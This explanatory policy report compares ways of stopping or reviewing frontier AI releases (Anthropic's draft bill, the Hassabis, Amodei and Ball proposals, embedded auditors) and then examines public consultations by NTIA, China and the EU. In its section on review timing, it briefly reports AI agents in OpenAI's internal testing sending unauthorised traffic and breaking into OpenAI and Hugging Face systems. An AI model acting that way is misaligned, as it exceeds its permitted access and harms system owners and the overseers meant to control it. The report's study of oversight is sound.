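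None of this shows that developers will use their knowledge well. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another but knows more and has different interests. A laboratory knows more about a new model's dangers than the public does, and it has stronger reasons to release the model.

Supporters of technical control add outside experts as a check. By July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They disagreed about who should have the authority to act on the experts' findings.

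### How Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to organisations it chose, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. It favoured those that build, maintain or protect widely used software, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. This made defensive sense, because one repair to an operating system protects everyone who runs it.

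Critics object that Anthropic made these choices without agreed criteria and without being accountable to anyone. An organisation it left out had no standard to cite and no outside body to complain to. Even a sensible principle, such as giving credible defenders the model first, requires someone to decide who qualifies. An American company will tend to think of the firms whose software its customers use, while people in a smaller country might prefer their government's cybersecurity agency.

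The decision would be harder still if an elected government had begun to jail its opponents. Giving its security agency the model might strengthen the government against them, but refusing might leave the country's hospitals exposed. Engineers have no special qualification for making that choice, and even political scientists disagree about when a country has stopped being a democracy.

In Anthropic's defence, someone had to choose the first users quickly, and a general release would have given attackers and defenders access on the same day. Agreeing criteria with outsiders might have taken months. These reasons justify the first round of access better than later ones, because a company that keeps adding users has time to publish its criteria. Under Executive Order 14409, the government now helps select early users, but it has not published any criteria either.

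### Three questions for any arrangement

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a test that applies equally to a laboratory, a technical body and a ministry. They would have each answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

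They use "saying no" to mean stopping the system, not recommending a delay or publishing a concern. A proper answer must contain a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation. An organisation that has never stopped anything may say so.

The working paper *Who Can Say No?* proposes measures but, as its authors acknowledge, does not show that they work. Three of its authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The questions are useful even without the measures, because an outsider could check the facts given in answer. In both GPT-2's staged release and Project Glasswing, the company could stop itself, but the arrangement gave no outsider the power to stop it.

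### Four designs for outside review

Four proposals would give outside reviewers a formal role. Hassabis published his in July 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He has since stepped down from running Google's AI work and now chairs the laboratory, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Amodei's proposal, from June, would have the government stop dangerous models as it grounds unsafe aircraft (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Ball would have the government license private regulators, which developers could choose to join. The fourth is a draft bill that Anthropic began circulating in October. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes it in detail.

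| Design | Who pays | Who sits on it | Who can block a release | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly the industry | A board with an independent majority, alongside industry, government and open-source representatives | Nobody at first; later the body, by failing a model | Hassabis describes no route |
| Amodei's aviation model | Public money if an agency does the testing; probably fees if private testers do | Agency staff, or accredited private testers under government oversight | The government | Probably the developer, in court, unless Congress rules it out |
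| Ball's private regulators | Probably developers, since the regulators would compete on cost | Each regulator's own staff, under government supervision | Nobody, since joining is voluntary | A developer could probably turn to a rival regulator |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers may pay the evaluators, but not according to results | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department; a judge decides | A federal judge, at the department's request | Probably either side, under ordinary court procedure |

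In all four, any right of appeal belongs mainly to the developer. A hospital that loses access to a model, or a resident who fears its release, has no clear place to object.

#### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis models his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA and would also oversee the new body, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). Fortune adds that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organisations.

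The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above them would count as "frontier-class". At first, developers would volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier-class model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The rule could cover open and closed models from any country, but models below the frontier would be exempt.

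Hassabis's essay says only that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that a majority of the board would be independent, and that this majority might include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

Even with an independent majority, the body would at first rely on the laboratories it tests, because it would develop the tests in consultation with them. Hassabis wants it eventually to write its own secret tests, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

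Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that voluntary compliance produces only suggestions. According to TechCentral, he says comparable international bodies, such as the Basel banking committee, worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. He also warns that a process limited to the companies lets governments appear active. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez competes with those laboratories, but his question about who may take part in writing the rules does not depend on his motives.

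TechCentral, a South African publication, notes that no African government would have a voice in the body, although it would help decide which models reach African markets. Hassabis also does not explain how an American body could make Chinese developers submit their models. Neither this body nor the UK regulator that the Commons committee wants could stop them from publishing weights.

Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed The Information's report that the companies, which had first wanted federal oversight, planned to create the body themselves. No launch had been confirmed by early December. If the companies start it without a statute, it can refuse to approve a model, but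 the developer will still be free to release it.

#### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei would, from the start, give the government the power to stop a release. According to Enterprise DNA, testers would look at four risks: help for cyberattackers, help with biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control over the model, and automated research that speeds up any of the other three. If a model failed, the government could block its release or reverse it. A government agency could run the tests, or accredited private organisations could do so under its supervision, much as they do for parts of aircraft certification.

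Amodei's plan goes well beyond the one OpenAI proposed at about the same time. Both call for expert testing, but only Amodei's requires the developer to wait after a failed test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the US regulator let Boeing check parts of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people. An AI agency short of specialists would be tempted to let developers check parts of their own work too. Amodei's plan therefore depends heavily on who employs the testers, even though the government has the last word.

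Congress has not created such an agency. Anthropic has since included a version of the plan in its draft bill, but with a much narrower power to stop a model.

#### Ball's private regulators

Ball's scheme depends on offering developers legal protection as an incentive to join a licensed regulator and meet its standards. For example, if a criminal used such a developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the developer would be protected if the victim sued it for failing to prevent the theft. Ball expects this protection to attract developers who would resist a compulsory regime. The government could license several regulators, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

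He would have them supervise whole companies instead of individual models. A regulator could then examine a developer's security practices and its internal use of unreleased systems, which a test just before launch might miss. This oversight would cover more of a developer's internal activity than Hassabis's 30-day review.

Competition among regulators could also reward the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but a developer that disliked all the regulators could still stay out of the scheme, accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits and release its model. Victims of misuse would also lose a possible claim against a certified developer without having had any part in the certification.

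The legal protection would need a statute, and Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of mid-October, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The scheme therefore remains a proposal at the federal level.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

Under the draft bill, registered evaluators would periodically assess frontier laboratories and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If the department wanted to suspend the model, it would have to persuade a judge of the federal district court in Washington to do so.

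The judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Anthropic says the Fable 5 jailbreak revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities, which would have fallen far short of this threshold. The bill would also bar every other federal body from halting a model on its own authority. The government therefore probably could not repeat its June directive.

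A judge is independent of both the developer and the administration, and a court order comes with reasons that a higher court can review, so the draft provides the appeal that De Mooy found missing from the current US procedure. But it sets a very high standard for government action, and Anthropic, which drafted it, would be subject to it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* contrasts it with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would let the government itself halt dangerous deployments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said on X that Anthropic's proposal was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than that bill, AFP reports.

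The draft would also override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had asked for "surgical" pre-emption that would leave other subjects, such as child safety, to the states, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. For California residents, federal rules would replace some made by their own state legislature, which would matter most if the federal rules were weaker.

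Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that Anthropic would not say how lawmakers had received its draft AI safety bill. Its views already carry weight in Congress. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl's unnamed sources, reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a binding law will still be difficult to pass, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

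### Auditors and employees inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also voluntarily committed to hosting independent evaluators permanently. Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic on 12 September 2026, when he also called for the industry to slow down, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the evaluators, from organisations such as the testing group METR, would have much the same access as employees to internal systems, training and safety practices.

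Such evaluators could notice a problem months before a reviewer who sees only the finished model, but they could not stop it. Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues identify three features of bank supervision that it lacks. The bank does not pay its supervisor directly, the supervisor has a known series of escalating warnings and orders, and the final step is a power to act, such as freezing a product. By their reading, no laboratory has yet said who outside the company can stop anything.

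Under the proposal, contracts would fill the gap. Participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to employ a supervisor in each laboratory. The supervisor could stop three kinds of action: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability, or letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment.

The power to stop would take effect only after an agreed number of laboratories had signed, so that no laboratory would have to commit alone. However, an agreement among competitors to slow down may break US antitrust law. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat it as a restriction of output and that existing exemptions give only partial protection.

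Bank supervisors also don't always use the powers they have. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor of AI laboratories would be similarly tempted to send another warning instead of ordering a stop, especially if stopping would set the company back by months.

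The White House accord of 29 September relies on auditors too. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the four layers of control that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes sure problems are fixed. The auditor cannot stop a release, and although the committee might be able to, its members are the company's own directors and nobody outside the company can compel them to act.

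The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece from AI Central, says the document is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout and names no auditors. The piece argues that the large laboratories lose little by signing because they already have these controls, while smaller rivals would bear the full cost if the accord became law.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but there is no stated penalty for missing them.

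Employees understand the systems at least as well as any auditor, and some have spoken out. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at the company, stayed but put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above ten per cent.

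The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" applies the same pressure collectively. Employees can embarrass a company by signing a letter or resigning, and the loss of skilled staff can slow it down, but they gain no authority over a training run or a release.

Any Toyota factory worker can pull a cord to stop the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give laboratory employees similar protection, with a written record of each objection made before the decision. An independent supervisor would know who had objected, but the public would learn only that someone had. The employee still could not stop the system, but a manager could no longer claim afterwards that nobody had raised the danger. Anthropic's draft bill contains whistleblower protections, which serve a similar purpose after the event.

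### When checking takes longer than building

The power to stop a model is of little use if reviewers reach their conclusion too late. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents during internal testing. They did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, by which time the agents had broken into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had full access and still took about two months to understand what they had seen, while Hassabis's body would have at most 30 days before release. This suggests that a fixed month may be too short for some problems, although one incident cannot establish how long a review should take.

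The gap between developers and reviewers may widen. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is harder to understand why they behave as they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Developers also increasingly use AI to build new models, which shortens the time between models and leaves reviewers less time to examine each one.

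Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory publish how long it took to build a new system and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope was fixed in advance. The laboratory would also state beforehand which checks it must complete before taking the next major step. A long review can still be poor, and a laboratory could start counting build time late to make the comparison look better. But it could publish both figures without revealing technical secrets or waiting for its competitors, and outsiders could see whether it was starting new models before anyone had finished checking the last one.

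## Consultation and joint drafting with stakeholders

Outside reviewers can only apply standards that already exist. Advocates of stakeholder consultation want the organisations that those standards affect, including AI developers, hospitals and civil rights groups, to help write them.

### The case for asking those affected

Stakeholders can tell officials about effects of a decision that officials would be slow to discover themselves and might not think to ask about. A university laboratory that studies open models knows which of its experiments would end if developers could no longer publish weights, and a hospital knows how long it would need to replace a model that a regulator had withdrawn. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, also argues from fairness that if AI will affect everyone, everyone should have a part in governing it,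 and that rules made only from the top down leave most people out.

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 public, intergovernmental and civil society organisations. They identified five benefits these organisations expect from involving stakeholders: a better balance of power, a better grasp of the setting where a system will be used, earlier warning of risks, more understanding and trust, and more public scrutiny. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten. Companies mostly involved stakeholders to please customers or comply with rules, and their practice delivered few of the five benefits. The study covers AI development rather than rulemaking, but a regulator could fail in the same way if it mainly consulted the organisations whose help it needed.

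The other main argument is that organisations comply more readily with rules they helped to write. They understand the text, have already removed unworkable requirements, and would find it awkward to attack a rule they had praised in draft. However, a company may also comply readily because it had the most burdensome requirements taken out.

### The NTIA's consultation on open weights

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on information policy, asked the public what the government should do about open weights. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had called for a consultation and a report. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) invited comments for 30 days, from 26 February to 27 March.

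Anyone could reply, and the agency received 332 comments. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 326:

| Type of respondent | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks, universities and research institutions | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business and trade associations | 9 | 3% |
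| Other | 4 | 1% |

Only four of the individuals wrote from outside the United States, although anyone in the world can download open weights. A third of the individuals, 81 people, gave no name. Most of those who identified themselves had a direct stake, for example as engineers, artists or teachers, and Aaronson found very few ordinary consumers.

The design of the consultation probably contributed to this. NTIA asked 52 questions, and most people answered one or two. Aaronson found only two speeches that publicised the request before it closed, both to Washington policy organisations. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares the NTIA consultation with those in Australia and Colombia. Australia has less than a tenth of the US population but received 510 submissions on its 2023 paper on responsible AI. It also held eleven roundtables and an online town hall for 345 people.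 Colombia received 73 responses, 42 of them from academics.

Aaronson complains that NTIA never showed how it had used the comments and that its final report contained no details of the public's response. The second claim is overstated, because NTIA's report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), quotes many comments in its endnotes. One note quotes 17 commenters, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, on "marginal risk", the additional risk that open weights pose compared with closed models or existing tools such as search engines. NTIA adopted marginal risk as its main test. However, the endnotes quote mostly organisations and named experts, and a member of the public who had written a page about her own work could not tell whether anyone had read it.

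Commenters also gave NTIA conflicting estimates of how long an open model takes to match a leading closed one. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted restrictions, estimated about a year and a half. The company Unlearn.AI suggested six months to a year for models comparable to OpenAI's. NTIA recommended that the government measure the gap itself, because that is how long officials have to act.

NTIA published no draft report, so outsiders can only compare what commenters requested with what the agency recommended. In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy mainly requested better forecasting of when highly capable AI would arrive and government action to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. NTIA proposed a monitoring system, which partly met the first request, but declined to restrict open weights for the time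 being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

That result was closer to what the Open Technology Institute (OTI) wanted. OTI (2024) had joined 46 other civil society organisations and academics in urging the commerce secretary to protect openness.

NTIA wrote the advice and the president kept the decision, but President Biden left office six months after the report appeared.

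A better feedback process can be simple. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) appeared online as a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version summarises the criticism and explains how it was handled. It does not attribute views to particular people, so commenters could be frank.

### China's comment period on generative AI

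The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI services on 11 April 2023 and accepted comments from anyone, by email or post, until 10 May. The regulator did not publish the comments, say how many it received or issue a reply, so outsiders cannot break down the respondents by sector or country.

The text nevertheless changed a great deal. The draft covered companies that developed or used generative AI to serve the public in China and would have made every provider pass a security assessment before launch. The final measures require this assessment only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. They also exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

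The regulator also softened several duties. The draft required developers to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, which nobody could do for text collected from the whole internet. The final version requires them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality. It also drops a three-month deadline for retraining or otherwise adjusting a model that had produced forbidden content so that it would not do so again. But the duty to uphold "core socialist values" stayed, and the public had no real opportunity to challenge it.

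Seven government bodies issued the final measures in July 2023, effective 15 August. Most of the changes suited Chinese AI companies, whose comments may have prompted them. But two of the seven bodies, the science ministry and the state planning commission, had their own reasons to want a competitive industry. Without the submissions or an explanation from the regulator, outsiders cannot tell how much the companies influenced the changes and how much came from bargaining inside the government.

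### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The European Union gave outsiders a longer and more active role. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late and left the duties for it rather vague. Filling in the details through formal standards would have taken too long, so the Act provided for a code of practice. Drafting the code therefore meant deciding much of what the law would require in practice, such as which dangers a developer must look for before releasing a frontier model.

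The Commission's AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals from around the world responded, according to the European Commission, and nearly as many attended the online opening session on 30 September. They included model developers, companies that build on others' models, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. By the end there were more than 1,400 participants, according to the AI Office's closing message, which CEPIC, the picture agencies' trade body, reposted in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The message does not break the total down by sector or country.

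Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the drafts of the GPAI Code of Practice. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, members could answer polls during online meetings, submit written questions, complete a questionnaire on each draft, or ask to speak. The organisers selected ten speakers in advance for each meeting. There were 18 working group meetings and plenaries, so if the limit applied to all of them, at most 180 people could speak. The AI Office counted more than 1,600 written responses over three drafts, or roughly 530 per draft.

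An organisation needed staff to participate fully. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on AI policy, joined all four groups and commented in writing on several drafts, which a small patients' association could hardly have done.

In addition to their place in the plenary, the AI Office invited developers of general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission said these workshops would let the developers contribute at every stage.

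The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. According to MediaLaws, criticism of the third draft led to a pause, during which developers were consulted. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after the opening session and about two months after the May deadline.

#### One provision from first draft to final text

The Code's treatment of discrimination shows how a provision could change during drafting. The drafters had to decide whether developers of the most powerful models must assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. For example, a hiring tool built on a frontier model might reject older applicants at thousands of companies at once.

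| Version | Where large-scale discrimination stood |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six listed types of systemic risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the main list, limited to illegal discrimination |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a separate list of risks that developers might consider |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Not among the four risks that every signatory must assess, but developers must consider fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, when looking for further systemic risks |

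The four compulsory risks are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Civil society groups objected to the third draft because discrimination by AI systems was already happening, while some of the compulsory risks were still largely hypothetical.

The drafters had a legal argument for the shorter list. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and discrimination isn't specific to those models because much weaker ones can also discriminate. Other parts of the Act and anti-discrimination law cover AI used in hiring. But those rules mainly apply to the company that sells or uses the hiring tool, and the model's developer may be the only one able to find a bias that affects every tool built on the model.

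*Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents its changes as refinements that left the Code's objectives intact. Groups concerned with discrimination saw its move to an optional list as a substantive change. The final version partly met their objection by requiring developers to consider discrimination, but a developer can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

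#### Who kept the decision

The chairs controlled the wording, the Commission and the member states judged whether the Code was adequate, and each developer chose whether to sign. If the drafting had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules itself.

This gave developers influence that nobody else had, because the Code would have governed hardly anyone if enough large developers had refused to sign. A digital rights group that disliked the final text could change nothing by refusing to support it. On Arnstein's ladder, most participants were therefore at consultation, or at best placation, while the developers came closer to partnership.

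The outcome only partly supports the claim that organisations comply with rules they helped to write. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although developers had been consulted at every stage. Some signatories may have been attracted mainly by the promise of an easier relationship with the regulator.

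### The Code and the advisory bodies in 2026

The Code has three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The copyright chapter covers all general-purpose models. The transparency chapter exempts models released under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk.

Developers can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a developer can follow the Code to show compliance with the Act until European standards arrive, in August 2027 or later. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, have to demonstrate compliance another way.

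The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them at first. Under the timetable in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), enforcement began in August 2026 for new models and will begin in August 2027 for those already on the market. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model poses a serious systemic risk, the Commission can also require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

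The Act requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the Code, particularly as standards emerge, but does not guarantee that the original participants can take part. Once standards replace the Code, much of the detailed work will move to European standards bodies, where company experts also do a large share of the drafting. A civil society group that spent nine months on the Code may have to start again under different procedures.

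The Act also created two permanent bodies through which outsiders can advise the Commission, one of which, the advisory forum, is for stakeholders. The Commission appoints the forum's members from industry, small firms, civil society and academia, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies and three standards organisations have permanent seats. The forum meets at least twice a year, publishes an annual report, and can give opinions when the Commission or the board of member states asks for them, but it has no vote on a model's release.

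The scientific panel consists of up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI developers. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to act on such an alert. It may demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, use its powers against the developer. The panel cannot stop a release itself, but it can raise a problem that officials have overlooked. The forum has no comparable way to open a case, so the Act gives independent experts a stronger role than affected organisations.

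### Did industry capture the Code?

Capture means bending a public decision towards the interests of the organisations it is meant to regulate. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that large developers had privileged access to the drafting of the EU's AI Code of Practice. In June Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati published "How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice" in *Tech Policy Press*. *Regulating AI Agents* cites the article and concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code, and that the result leaves developers considerable discretion over how to comply.

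There is strong evidence that developers had more access than other participants. They could attend everything open to the others and also had their own workshops. They were consulted again after the third draft, when the remaining disputes were being settled. A developer could explain to a chair in some detail why a test was impractical, while a civil rights group might have had to compete for one of ten speaking slots.

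In the Commission's defence, the AI Act itself distinguishes between the two groups. It lets the AI Office invite model developers to help draw up codes, and says that civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Separate meetings also have a practical use, since only the developers know how they train and test their unreleased models, and they may not want to discuss this in front of competitors. The Commission also stressed that independent experts wrote the text. The Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) presents the drafts as reflecting the views of around 1,000 stakeholders from both the working groups and the developers' workshops. But the Act did not require separate workshops, and the AI Office could have offered civil society equivalent meetings.

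It is harder to show that unequal access changed the text. The shorter list of compulsory risks suited developers, but the drafters' reading of the Act could also explain it. The final Code still includes requirements that developers had reasons to resist, such as outside evaluation of the most capable models in many cases. Meta complained that the Code went beyond the law, but that does not settle the question, because a company could lose an argument despite privileged access or complain about a text it had already weakened.

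*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's general point that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. A proper test for capture of the Code would compare the 1,600 written responses with each draft and look for changes that only one side had requested. It would also need records of the developers' workshops, because a company had no reason to write down what it could tell the chairs in person. The published complaints rest mainly on who had access and when, not on such a full comparison.

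Regulated companies can also gain influence by supplying more technical information than anyone else can check, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture". Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in 2,664 comments on 40 US government dockets about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and tested the results against comments they had marked up by hand.

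After adjusting for comment length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control over what regulators know. Their study measured what commenters supplied, not what officials used, and could not cover private meetings. It also did not establish whether companies had funded the research that other commenters cited.

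### Why the number of comments does not measure influence

People choose whether to comment, so commenters' views can differ sharply from those of the public. Ball used language models to read all 332 submissions to NTIA. In Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, he reports that the models classed about 80 per cent as broadly in favour of open models, though his own impression was nearer 70 per cent. Yet in a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, which Aaronson cites, only 23 per cent supported "open sourcing powerful AI models" and 47 per cent were opposed.

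Neither figure is very reliable. Ball had submitted a comment himself, favours open models, and did not check the classification by hand. The poll was for an institute that campaigns on AI risk, and its question mentioned biological weapons. Even so, the gap between the figures is too large to treat a count of comments as a measure of public opinion.

A count also depends on what is treated as a single comment. The letter that OTI signed with 46 others counts once, while a campaign in which 5,000 people send the same paragraph counts 5,000 times. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and kept fewer than a fifth. They removed mass campaigns because earlier research had found that these had little measurable effect on final rules. They also dropped 10,452 submissions, four-fifths of them from individuals, as too short to have much substance. The choice was reasonable for a study of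 evidence, but an agency that filtered comments the same way would exclude most of the members of the public who wrote to it.

The content of comments often matters more than their number. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which respondents valued data and technical recommendations. But the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues have found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Larger computer-based studies have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what the rules contain.

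An agency can also cite a comment without being influenced by it. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, because a record of considering comments helps to defend a rule in court. By contrast, NTIA adopted the test that the 17 commenters in its endnote wanted.

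Even there, the comments may not have caused the choice. On 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that the agency had "already learned" the importance of focusing on marginal risk. Early comments may have persuaded him, or he may have reached that view in meetings before any were submitted. Political change can also make comments irrelevant, as happened when a new administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule.

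An agency could make its consultations easier to judge by publishing a short table with its decision. For each main request, the table would show who made it, what the draft said, what the final text says and why. Officials could still give misleading reasons, but a small organisation could see whether they had understood its point, and a researcher could check whether developers' requests succeeded more often than anyone else's.

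## Citizens' assemblies and other panels chosen by lot

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery, whereas a public consultation includes only people who choose to reply. The organisers also give members time to study the question before they make a recommendation or decision.

### Who may accept a risk on other people's behalf

In an interview in October 2026, Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

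The objection holds even if Altman has judged the odds correctly. Suppose testers agree that publishing a model's weights carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and that researchers who use the weights will save 50 lives. Someone who compares expected deaths would publish, because that means 10 expected deaths against 50 lives saved. Someone who thinks nobody may expose strangers to such a risk without their consent would refuse. The testers can correct both people's figures, but their expertise does not settle which principle should win.

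Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, sees the same problem in "We Must Act Now", a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July 2026. She points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that the statement calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, and mentions society only as the beneficiary.

Elections give voters little control over how a government makes such judgements. Wiblin describes AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important driver of the voter backlash in the November 2026 congressional elections, even though government policy on AI was far from what voters said they wanted. An assembly can concentrate on a single question. However, voters can dismiss a minister but can't choose or remove an assembly's members, so an assembly's advice is easier to justify than a binding decision.

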